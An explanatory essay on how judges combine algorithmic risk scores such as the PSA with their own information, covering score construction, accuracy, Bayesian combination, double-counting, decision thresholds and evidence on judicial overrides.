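# How judges combine algorithmic risk predictions with their own information, and what this does to deterrence

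## What risk scores are and how courts use them

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to offend again or miss a court date, based on recorded facts about that person. Many American courts show these scores to judges deciding on bail or a sentence, and some parole boards use them to decide whom to release. In most places the score is advisory, so the judge doesn't have to follow it.

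Police arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing from parked cars. He has one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), and another charge against him is still open. At his first hearing, the judge has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and hears the defence lawyer describe his job and family. She also has a sheet that rates his risk of a new arrest at 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. She must decide how much weight to give that score, given everything else she knows. If judges come to rely on such scores, this may also affect people's reasons to obey the law. The weight that leads to the fewest mistakes about this man may not be the one that best deters other people from stealing.

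### How a score is built

The 4 comes from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions, according to Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg's *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2025). The PSA separately predicts whether, before the case ends, the defendant will miss a hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence. It uses nine facts: his age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, any earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, hearings missed in the past two years, hearings missed before that, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. The scoring guide, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), assigns points to each answer. The table below shows the totals for the 21-year-old man. Its last row shows how often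 defendants with the same result had that outcome in the two New Mexico court districts Severson and colleagues studied.

| Recorded fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All other factors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total points | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Result on the judge's sheet | 3 out of 6 | 4 out of 6 | no violence flag |
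| Observed rate in New Mexico | 27% | 28% | 5% |

Small facts can change a person's score. If the man had been 23, he would have had two fewer points and a new-arrest score of 3, for which the observed rate was 20%. Under the rules in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), scorers use his age at the arrest, not at the time of the alleged theft, so a slow police investigation could lower his score. The manual also bars scorers from using juvenile records or anything the defendant tells an interviewer. His job and family therefore cannot affect the score, however much they affect whether he will appear in court.

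Most tools in use are about this simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, that the PSA's weights seem to be logistic regression results rounded to whole numbers. Logistic regression is a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker discloses little about it, appears to add up weighted factors in a similar way. The only working system they could find that uses more advanced machine learning belongs to Pennsylvania's parole board. Simulations give mixed evidence on whether such methods predict crime better than simpler ones, perhaps because there are so few inputs. A PSA score can be calculated by hand, although Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) strictly prohibit this to avoid human error.

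The same requirements forbid courts to merge the three results into one number. To turn the scores into a recommendation, each locality designs a grid that matches them to conditions of release, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls a Release Conditions Matrix. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the grid recommends a signature bond (release on a signed promise), a small cash bail or a large one, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024). Identical scores can lead to different conditions in different places because each grid includes a local policy about how much risk is too much. So a judge who overrides, meaning that she departs from what the score or its recommendation suggests, may doubt the prediction, or she may accept it entirely and disagree with the policy.

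### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen person who went on to offend a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. In 10,872 New Mexico felony cases, Severson and colleagues found an AUC of 0.713 for missed hearings, 0.678 for new arrests and 0.584 for the violence flag, which they rate as poor. The systematic reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found similar values, 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools and 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people. PATTERN, the federal prison system's tool, does somewhat better, at 0.745 to 0.776 in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

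Tools of this quality are good at sorting defendants into risk groups but bad at predicting what an individual will do. In New Mexico, 8% of defendants with the lowest new-arrest score had a new arrest or charge, compared with 40% of those with the highest score, 6. If the rates hold for everyone with a 6, a judge who detained them all would lock up about three people who would have had no new arrest or charge for every two who would have had one. The violence flag is weaker still, since 87% of flagged defendants had no violent arrest.

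These rates cover only people whom judges released, so they can't show whether detaining the others was a mistake. Because of this selective labels problem, Severson and colleagues had to leave out defendants who stayed in custody throughout. If judges had good reasons for holding those people, the observed 28% understates the average risk among all defendants who score 4. The courts also ordered supervision for 39% of the sample, which may have lowered some rates. In one district, 24% of defendants had a new arrest or charge, compared with 18% in the other.

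The tools predict arrests, which depend on where police look as well as on what people do. The National Institute of Justice found that PATTERN's general tools overpredict the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. It hopes that training the tools on reconvictions instead of arrests might reduce the gap. In New Mexico, nobody could properly compare racial and ethnic groups because the records lacked race or ethnicity for 65% of the sample.

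### Where predictions enter

At bail, the judge decides whether to release a person who is still presumed innocent, and on what conditions. This is the decision that a prediction comes closest to settling, because the law directs the judge to consider the same risks that the PSA estimates.

At sentencing, the judge chooses the kind and length of punishment for a convicted offender. Risk is one consideration among several, since she may also care about what the offender deserves and what will deter others. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, describe how American sentencing relied on risk until the mid-1970s, turned towards retribution, and returned to risk as states looked for ways to reduce their prison populations. Virginia was the first state to include a risk tool in its sentencing guidelines.

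Parole boards decide whether a prisoner can safely leave before his term ends. In federal prisons, a rule ties some credit directly to a prisoner's risk category, and no official weighs that category against other impressions of him. An eligible prisoner earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programmes. He earns 5 more if PATTERN, the prisons' risk assessment tool, puts him at minimum or low risk and his risk has not risen over two assessments.

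Liability decisions are different because the court must decide whether the defendant did what the prosecutor or plaintiff alleges and, in a civil case, whether the defendant owes compensation. The parties usually negotiate settlements themselves, based on what each side expects a court to find, though a judge may encourage a settlement and in some kinds of case must approve it. If both sides trust a model that gives the plaintiff a 60% chance of winning $100,000, they have reason to settle somewhere near $60,000, before legal costs.

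### Predicting a past act and predicting a future one

The PSA, COMPAS and PATTERN all forecast what a person will do. Predicted guilt is a model's estimate of the probability that a defendant committed the act on trial. The two are easy to confuse because a long record raises suspicion of both past guilt and future crime. The score of 4 on the judge's sheet does not indicate whether this man broke into the cars. If the police had arrested the wrong man, also 21 and with the same record, he would have scored 4 as well. The only fact about the present case that the PSA uses is whether the charge is violent, which depends on what the defendant is accused of rather than the evidence against him.

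Deterrence depends on whether a person can change the court's information by obeying the law. Evidence of the act is information that would probably be different had he not committed it, such as his fingerprint inside a car or stolen goods in his bag. Fixed characteristics, such as his age or neighbourhood, are the same either way. The base rate, written α, is the share of people with given fixed characteristics who commit the act. If 20 in every 1,000 young men in a district steal from cars, α is 2%. The strength of evidence, written s, is the probability of the evidence if the person is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. If a witness would pick out the guilty man 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, the identification has strength 6. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has strength 1 and is useless.

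Private information is what the judge knows about a case that is not in the model's data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. They distinguish it from noise, such as demeanour or the judge's own tiredness, which sways her but predicts little. The two are probably hard to tell apart in court, because a judge infers remorse largely from demeanour.

The incentive to comply is the punishment a person can expect if he breaks the law minus the punishment he can expect if he obeys it. Suppose a thief has a 30% chance of spending ten months in jail, and an innocent person has a 5% chance of getting the same sentence by mistake. Their expected punishments are three months and half a month, so the incentive to comply is two and a half months. If courts convict more readily and both risks rise by ten percentage points, they hand out more punishment, but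 the incentive is still two and a half months.

### What makes a score advisory in law

Garrett and Monahan report that American states have generally made risk tools advisory, not presumptive or mandatory. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court likewise let sentencing judges consider a COMPAS score but not treat it as decisive. Virginia wrote the principle into law in 2025. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires a judge or other responsible official to make every decision on pretrial release, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation and parole, and none may go ahead "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Parties may still raise any legally permitted challenge or objection to a tool's prediction. The statute covers any algorithm that analyses data and generates predictions, a definition broad enough to include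 a simple points system. It does not specify how much weight a prediction should get, so a judge who adopted every recommendation would still be making the decisions.

The European Union's AI Act classes court tools as "high-risk", which means it allows them but imposes duties on those who make and use them. The class covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a concrete set of facts, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as mediation and arbitration (Springlex, 2024). That language fits a tool for predicting liability better than one for predicting reoffending. Article 5, which deals directly with crime prediction, bans systems that predict offending solely from profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of a person's part in a crime when verifiable facts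 already link that person to it.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That law took effect in July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Commission takes the view in draft guidelines, summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, that human involvement is one of the things the rules require and does not change a system's classification, so keeping a human in charge would not exempt a court's tool. The guidelines are not binding, and they leave out tools that lawyers use for their own clients, as the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) points out.

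Judges also use more general AI tools, including language models, which generate text. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a recent survey in which more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who replied used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research. This small group may not be typical, since judges interested in AI are more likely to reply. New York's court system considers general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing because they can invent citations. Its advisory committee on AI tells judges that they may delegate drafting to AI but must exercise judgment themselves.

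## How much weight a judge should give a score

Advisory rules let the judge decide how much weight to give a score. If she wants only to predict correctly, she can work out that weight from the laws of probability. It depends on what she knows that the score leaves out and how reliable that information is, so it isn't a fixed share, such as half for the score and half for her own impression.

### What the model uses and what the judge knows

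In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the model's prediction depends only on the recorded facts, X. The judge's prediction also depends on her private information, U, and on noise, ε, so she has more information than the model uses but also more sources of error.

The sheets that judges receive can themselves contain a good deal of U. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail in a large mid-Atlantic city where the sheet gave two risk scores and a recommendation. It also included information the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and the defendant's address. In about 10% of cases, a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, usually that the defendant seemed a threat to the community. Angelova and colleagues treat these notes as private information that helps to predict misconduct. Their examples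 of private information that doesn't help include whether a local football team won that week.

### The combination rule

The rule is easiest to state in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the score implies a 30% chance of a new arrest. That is about right for the 21-year-old accused of stealing from cars. His new-arrest score of 4 corresponded to a rate of 28% in New Mexico, and *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County in California, implies 32%. At 30%, the odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or 3/7.

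Now the judge learns a further fact, U. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the man reoffends given X and U is

P(reoffends | X) × P(U | reoffends, X) ÷ P(U | X).

The chance that he does not reoffend has the same form, with "does not reoffend" in place of "reoffends". Dividing one expression by the other removes P(U | X), which appears in both, and leaves

odds after = odds implied by the score × likelihood ratio of U, given X.

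The likelihood ratio is how common the fact is among people who will reoffend, divided by how common it is among people who won't. Both groups include only people with the same recorded facts. The ratio works like the strength of evidence in a trial, except that it concerns a future act.

In an invented example, 1,000 released men have the same recorded facts as the defendant, and 300 of them will be arrested again. Of those 300, 60% have recently lost a job, compared with 20% of the other 700. The likelihood ratio for a recent job loss is therefore 3 (60% divided by 20%).

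| | New arrest | No new arrest | Share with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently lost a job | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| Did not | 120 | 560 | 18% |
| All | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The formula gives the same answer as the table. The odds are 3/7 × 3 = 9/7, which is a chance of 9/16, or 56%. The second row is easy to forget, but if losing a job raises a defendant's estimated risk, keeping one must lower it. A judge who raises her estimate for the men who lost their jobs without lowering it for the rest will overestimate risk on average.

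*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) applies the same formula to a person who sees a machine's probability and then gathers her own information. In the paper's standard case, the two sources are independent given the true answer, so she can multiply the odds implied by the machine's probability by the ordinary likelihood ratio of what she has found. Without that independence, she must use the likelihood ratio among cases that got the same prediction.

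The rule also needs a sound starting probability. A score of 3 out of 6 is not a probability, and the same score can stand for different risks. The Calaveras grid gives defendants with a missed-hearing score of 3 an 81% chance of appearing, and so a 19% chance of missing a hearing, while 27% of New Mexico defendants with that score missed one. A new fact with a ratio of 3 raises the 19% to 41% and the 27% to 53%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies publish measures of how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, known as calibration.

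A simple tool may not make the best use of the recorded facts. The PSA, for example, gives an 18-year-old and a 22-year-old the same points for age. Angelova and colleagues note that many pretrial algorithms are simple by design and only roughly approximate the best prediction from those facts. A judge could therefore improve on a score by reweighing facts it already includes, but only if she knows how the points misstate the risk. Otherwise she is probably counting the same fact twice.

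### Counting the same fact twice

The man's pending charge supplies three of his six points for new arrest, and the prosecutor emphasizes it at the hearing. Across all defendants, a pending charge might well be three times as common among those who go on to reoffend as among those who don't. But all men with the same recorded facts have a pending charge, so among them the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 30%. A judge who multiplies the odds by 3 anyway counts the charge twice and arrives at 56%.

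Partial overlap is harder to spot. Suppose an officer mentions that the man is well known to local police, which may largely be another way of describing his record. If being well known to police is three times as common among reoffenders as among non-reoffenders overall, but only 1.2 times as common when comparing people with his record, the estimate should rise to 34%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example that shows how much damage this can do. One patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because healthy people are so numerous. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and always agrees with her, the probability stays at 6.5% after both flags.

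People tend to overlook the correlation between their own information and an algorithm's predictions. In a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists made this mistake and also gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information. Amin and colleagues cite experiments and studies of financial decisions that point to the same neglect of correlation. None of this evidence is about judges in particular, but a judge who sees both a defendant's record and a score computed from it is in much the same position as the radiologists.

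Amin and colleagues work out when such a person would be better off without the machine. They split its effect into the value of what it adds to her knowledge, minus a penalty for how badly she uses it. The overlap, written λ, is the share of the machine's information that she already has. If she wrongly treats the two sources as independent, a machine with λ below one half still helps her, however weak it is. Above one half, a weak machine makes her worse, because most of what it contributes is information she then counts twice. It starts to help only when its precision (one divided by the variance of its error) exceeds

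(2λ − 1) × (precision of what everyone knew beforehand + precision of her own information).

In one of the paper's examples, both precisions are 1 and λ is 0.67. The machine's precision must then reach 0.68 before the judge gains from seeing its prediction. Once it reaches about 1.1, she would do better to leave the decision to the machine. The range in which the two together beat either one alone is therefore narrow, and it disappears when the overlap is above 0.75.

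A judge can learn something from the PSA even though its nine inputs are all in the court's records and λ looks close to 1. The model assumes that a person who has a fact already uses it correctly, but a judge may know the man's age and record without knowing that together they imply a 30% risk. So a λ close to 1 doesn't mean that judges should never see the PSA.

One remedy is to show the judge what information the score already uses. The mid-Atlantic city's sheet did this by listing the algorithm's risk factors. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, Moehring proposed a more ambitious remedy, training the AI on information that its users are not already focusing on so that the AI's information and theirs are independent by design.

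### Ignoring the score, following it, or combining the two

A score deserves no weight when the judge knows something that settles the question without it. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) quotes the surgeon Atul Gawande's example of a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema next week. Anyone who knows that a particular person has a broken leg will predict better than the formula. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues note, some people stay in jail after the judge grants a signature bond, because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. A judge who knows of such a hold can be nearly sure that the defendant will not break into cars next week. If the hold has a likelihood ratio of 1/1,000, a score of 30% becomes 0.04% and a score of 60% becomes 0.15%, so no plausible score would change her answer. If the score predicts guilt instead,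 reliable footage of the defendant in another city at the time of the theft would have the same effect.

At the other extreme, a judge who knows nothing beyond X should follow the score. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) explains that she can't tell people with the same recorded data apart, so her best forecast for each of them is the share of that group who have the outcome. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the person reoffended, 0 if not), where lower is better. In a group where 30% reoffend, forecasting 30% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.21. The double-counting judge's 56% gives 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by forecasting 50% for everyone. The argument assumes that the judge and the formula have the same information and that the group's rate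 is known, so it doesn't apply to a judge with real private information.

Between these extremes, a judge should combine her own estimate with the score, and how far she moves from the score should vary from case to case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people in practice average their own prediction and the algorithm's with a constant weight, regardless of what else they know. Suppose a judge always weights the two equally. For the man with the immigration hold, her own estimate is near zero and the score is 30%, so she ends up at about 15%. For another man, she has no extra information, but a bad feeling leads her to estimate 50%. The score is again 30%, so she ends up at 40%. She therefore relies on the score too much when she knows the most and too little when she knows the least. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, describes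 the experimental findings on this habit similarly.

### Why noise lowers the weight of her own reading

So far we have assumed that the judge perceives U without error. In practice she may be wrong about whether the man lost his job or whether his remorse is sincere, and an unreliable reading of a fact has a lower likelihood ratio than the fact itself.

Suppose the judge is wrong about a quarter of the 1,000 men who have lost a job and a quarter of those who have not. She will then believe that 55% of the men who will reoffend have lost a job (three quarters of the 60% who have, plus a quarter of the 40% who have not), and 35% of the others. The ratio drops from 3 to 55/35, or about 1.6, so her estimate for a man she believes has lost a job should be 40% instead of 56%. If she were wrong half the time, the ratio would be 1 and her estimate should stay at 30%, however vivid her impression.

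A judge may not notice how poor her own reading of a case is. In an online experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants judged whether statements were true or false with the help of an AI's probability estimate. They responded to the AI's prediction about as strongly as they should have, but far too strongly to their own information. This overconfidence explained almost all of their underuse of the AI. The radiologists, by contrast, also underrated the AI.

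A judge also adds noise when she goes over the recorded facts herself, because, unlike a formula, she may weigh the same record differently on different days. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for their own forecast with asking how far their private information should move the algorithm's forecast. Asking only for the adjustment gives more accurate forecasts, because it removes people's random errors in handling the public data. The advantage grows with those errors and shrinks with the errors people make about their private information. A perfectly consistent forecaster would do equally well with either question. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. For a bail judge, this would mean starting from the sheet's 30% and asking what the hearing has added, rather than forming an overall impression first and then comparing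 it with the score.

### From a probability to a decision

Even if the 56% estimate is exactly right, whether to detain the man depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Imai and colleagues set the loss from releasing someone who then offends at 1 and measure other losses against it. Let c be the loss from detaining someone who would not have offended, and p the probability of a new offence if the man is released. Releasing him has an expected loss of p, and detaining him has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c, so the judge should detain him when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

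| Cost of a needless detention (c) | Detain above | Decision at 30% | Decision at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of a missed offence | 25% | detain | detain |
| Equal to a missed offence | 50% | release | detain |
| Three times a missed offence | 75% | release | release |

Knowing about the lost job changes the decision only in the middle row. With or without that information, a severe judge would detain the defendant and a lenient one would release him, so private information can be accurate without changing the decision.

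The formula leaves out the harm of jailing a man who would have reoffended. If that harm is half as great as the harm of the offence that jailing him prevents, the threshold in the middle row rises from 50% to 67%, so the judge releases him.

Even among New Mexico defendants with the highest new-arrest score, only 40% were arrested again, so a judge who thought a needless detention as bad as a new arrest would detain nobody on the score alone. To detain that whole group, she would have to think a new arrest at least one and a half times as bad as a needless detention. That may be reasonable for a violent crime but much less so for shoplifting. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether 20% or 45% should count as high risk, and whether the bar should be lower for violent crimes. They regard the choice as normative, not empirical. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* makes a related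 point, which it calls "metrical determinism". Once somebody has chosen how to grade decisions, the best action follows mechanically, so the hard choice is how to grade them.

The 21-year-old's two scores would put him at Level 1 of three in Calaveras County's release grid. If the judge has a new fact with ratio 3, his risk rises from 32% to 59%. The grid assigns Level 3 to people with the same missed-hearing score and a new-arrest score of 6, whose risk is lower than his, at 53%. The judge can therefore depart from the recommended Level 1 while agreeing with the score and the county's policy, because she is applying that policy to a better estimate.

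Other departures are unrelated to the risk estimate. Advancing Pretrial's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* gives the example of a person with no criminal record who is charged with a first-degree violent offence. He gets a very low PSA score, and a grid based on the scores alone would treat him as low-risk, so many places consider the seriousness of the charge separately.

Youth is a more awkward example because it can pull in opposite directions. Being young raises the new-arrest score, and that prediction may be right. At sentencing, though, a judge may believe that a 21-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same theft, or that prison would do him more harm. She could then accept the 30% estimate and still give him a shorter sentence than his risk suggests. It would be a mistake to justify that sentence by lowering her estimate to 15%. She should adjust her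 threshold instead, because changing the probability would make her prediction wrong for every other purpose, including deciding how closely to supervise him.

A judge has less room at bail to pursue goals other than predicting risk. For example, the judges Angelova and colleagues studied may not hold a refusal to admit guilt against a defendant, though each can still have her own threshold for release. At sentencing, algorithms often address only some of the goals the law allows. A sentence that departs from the score is therefore weak evidence that the judge predicted badly, or that she was trying to predict at all.

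### Dividing cases between people and models

If people are bad at combining predictions with their own information, courts might do better to let the model decide some cases and judges decide the rest. The theoretical work on this is mostly about other fields, but it helps to show what a court would need to know before dividing cases this way.

A court cannot rely on a fixed formula to combine the judge's probability with the model's. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers forecasters whose probabilities are all accurate on average. It proves that any method of turning those probabilities into yes-or-no answers must in effect defer to one forecaster if it is never to do worse than the least accurate of them. The difficulty is again that the forecasters' information may overlap. Suppose 30% of defendants reoffend, and judge and model each put a man at 60%. The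 combined probability is 60% if they relied on the same facts, but 84% if their facts were independent, and the court can't tell which is right from the two numbers alone. Combining works when the court has something more to rely on, such as knowledge of who used which facts. The theorem still allows one party to decide and the other to step in only for obvious errors. A judge who follows the score unless she sees a "broken leg", a rare and decisive fact the model lacks, would come close to that.

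Agarwal and colleagues measured how often people were right when they saw each possible AI probability, and compared that with how often they would have been right by copying the AI. This method doesn't require a model of how people think. Someone who reasoned correctly would be right at least as often as the AI, because she could always ignore her own information. But when the AI was confident, participants were right less often than it was. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases alone and to give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Hiding the prediction in the uncertain cases made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. When the researchers replaced the original 2024 model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best policy still sent some cases to people, but it was barely more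 accurate than the AI alone.

Dividing cases between an algorithm and people is less promising for bail than for fact-checking, because a fact-checking AI can be nearly certain, whereas the New Mexico new-arrest rates ranged only from 8% to 40%. A court could let the tool release the lowest-scoring defendants and leave the others to judges, but Virginia's statute would not allow decisions without a human. Agarwal and colleagues also tested what to do when a person must decide every case. Showing people the prediction every time worked best, and reducing it to three levels worked about as well as giving the exact probability. If that carries over to judges, they lose little by seeing a score from 1 to 6 instead of a percentage.

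Iakovlev and Liang study the value of an evaluator who can tailor her questions to the person in front of her. In their model, an algorithm uses the same long list of facts for everybody, while a human learns fewer facts but can learn different ones about each person. They assume that the human's conversation with each person turns up whichever facts help that person most. Even so, the advantage of tailoring shrinks towards zero, on average, as the number of possible facts grows. More facts mean more chances to find a striking one, but each small selection of facts then shifts the evaluation less, and this second effect is larger. With enough possible facts, someone who wants an accurate evaluation should therefore prefer the algorithm. This can already hold with 14 facts in total if the algorithm covers 90% of the less standard facts and the human 10%.

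The result assumes that nobody knows beforehand which of the unusual facts matter or in what direction. When people do know, context can still be valuable. A defence lawyer knows that a hospital bed or an immigration hold matters, and the PSA's few inputs cover far less than 90% of what a court could find out. Iakovlev and Liang also exclude information that the algorithm cannot have, for example for privacy reasons. Their theorem is therefore a reason to doubt a vague faith that each defendant's story will reveal something, but a much weaker reason to doubt a judge who can name the fact and explain why it changes the odds.

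A judge has to gather her own information, which the discussion so far has taken as given. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) studied how to divide decisions between people and AI when people choose how hard to work. Agarwal and colleagues cite this work for the finding that withholding part of an AI's prediction can be useful, because people gather less information of their own when they see a precise prediction. In the fact-checking experiment, participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little to reduce the quality of their information.

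## Whether judges improve on the score when they depart from it

A judge who knows something useful that the score leaves out should sometimes depart from it. Judges often depart from scores, but it is hard to tell whether this helps, because a court can learn how a person behaves on release only if a judge releases him.

### The selective labels problem

Suppose a tool rates 100 defendants as low-risk. A judge releases 80 of them and detains 20, and police later rearrest 8 of the 80, or 10%. The court's records would look the same whether she used her private information to pick out the 20 most dangerous defendants or detained 20 who were no more dangerous than the rest, so we can't tell from them whether she improved on the score.

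Researchers can't observe how detained people would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. They can't solve it by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because that assumes the judge had no useful private information, which is what they want to test. Using their bail data, Angelova and colleagues supposed first that none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved and then that all of them would. Under these assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, a range too wide to settle the question.

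When cases are assigned at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so comparing their results helps estimate how risky the detained defendants were. Suppose that judges who release 80% of the defendants scored as low-risk see 10% of those released rearrested, and judges who release 90% see 11%. Extending that line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated 12%, or 12 rearrests per 100 low-risk defendants. A judge who releases 80 of the 100 sees 8 rearrests, which leaves 4 among the 20 she detains, a rate of 20%. The defendants she detains are twice as risky as those she releases, so she has information that the score left out.

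The weak point is the assumption that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judge. This assumption matters less when some judges release nearly everybody, because the line then has to be extended only a short distance.

### Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges worked in shifts, so chance largely determined whether a defendant got a strict or lenient judge. The judges detained 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

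Some of these overrides may reflect disagreement with the release policy, not with the prediction. To set policy differences aside, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm as if it released the same share of defendants she did. The algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, and an estimated 13.8% of that group would miss a hearing or be arrested again if released. A judge who also releases 84% is choosing better than the algorithm if the misconduct rate among those she releases is below 13.8%, and worse if it is above.

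About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. The 90% figure describes the judges as a group, because most individual estimates are too noisy to show reliably how good a particular judge is. But luck doesn't fully explain the differences between judges. If a judge's misconduct rate was one point further above the algorithm's than another judge's in the first half of their cases, it was on average 0.69 points further above in the second half.

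An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people by lottery, but this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. A lottery would give a misconduct rate of 14.7%, the estimate for all defendants, while the rate among people the judges released was 15.9%. If these figures are right, only about 9% of the people detained would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges were detaining the safer defendants. But the 14.7% could easily be off by two points, so the rate for detained people could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

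Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate among released people. But the number of incidents would have risen from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 people arrested, because more people would have been released.

The 90% figure is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The share was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, in case judges cared more about serious crimes than about missed hearings. The result also doesn't depend on an unusually good algorithm, since the city's tool is a simple points system. When the comparison was with a more advanced machine-learning model, 95% of judges did worse.

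### What the better judges do with other facts

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To study how, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The stronger group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably included some who didn't beat it. The stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

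The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for people with similar scores and records. The researchers modeled each group's decisions using only the recorded facts. If every judge had followed her group's model, the two groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rates, both slightly higher than the algorithm's. The stronger judges actually did better than their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The gap between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used information outside the recorded facts.

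Weaker judges were less likely than stronger judges to release people whose sheets showed that they had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose sheets included an aggravating factor noted by a pretrial officer, which did predict it. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and less on race.

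Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant, a kind of noise that a formula avoids. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a person accused of committing a very serious violent crime, such as murder or rape, while on pretrial release. Over their next four shifts, weaker judges released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often, while stronger judges hardly changed. Across all judges, the extra detentions did not noticeably reduce misconduct among released defendants, and release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift.

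Experience, political affiliation and having been a prosecutor did not predict which judges could be trusted with overrides. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but with only 62 judges this difference could easily be due to chance.

The stronger judges' advantage may not come entirely from better prediction. They were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct among the defendants she releases, even if she chooses whom to release no better than her colleagues. She would still be using private information well, but to choose release conditions rather than to correct a score.

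### Earlier evidence from New York

The comparison at equal release rates builds on a study of New York City bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. Kleinberg's team trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated the results of letting it make the decisions. It could have reduced misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more misconduct. These are upper figures partly because nobody can know how defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained would have behaved, so the team tried several assumptions.

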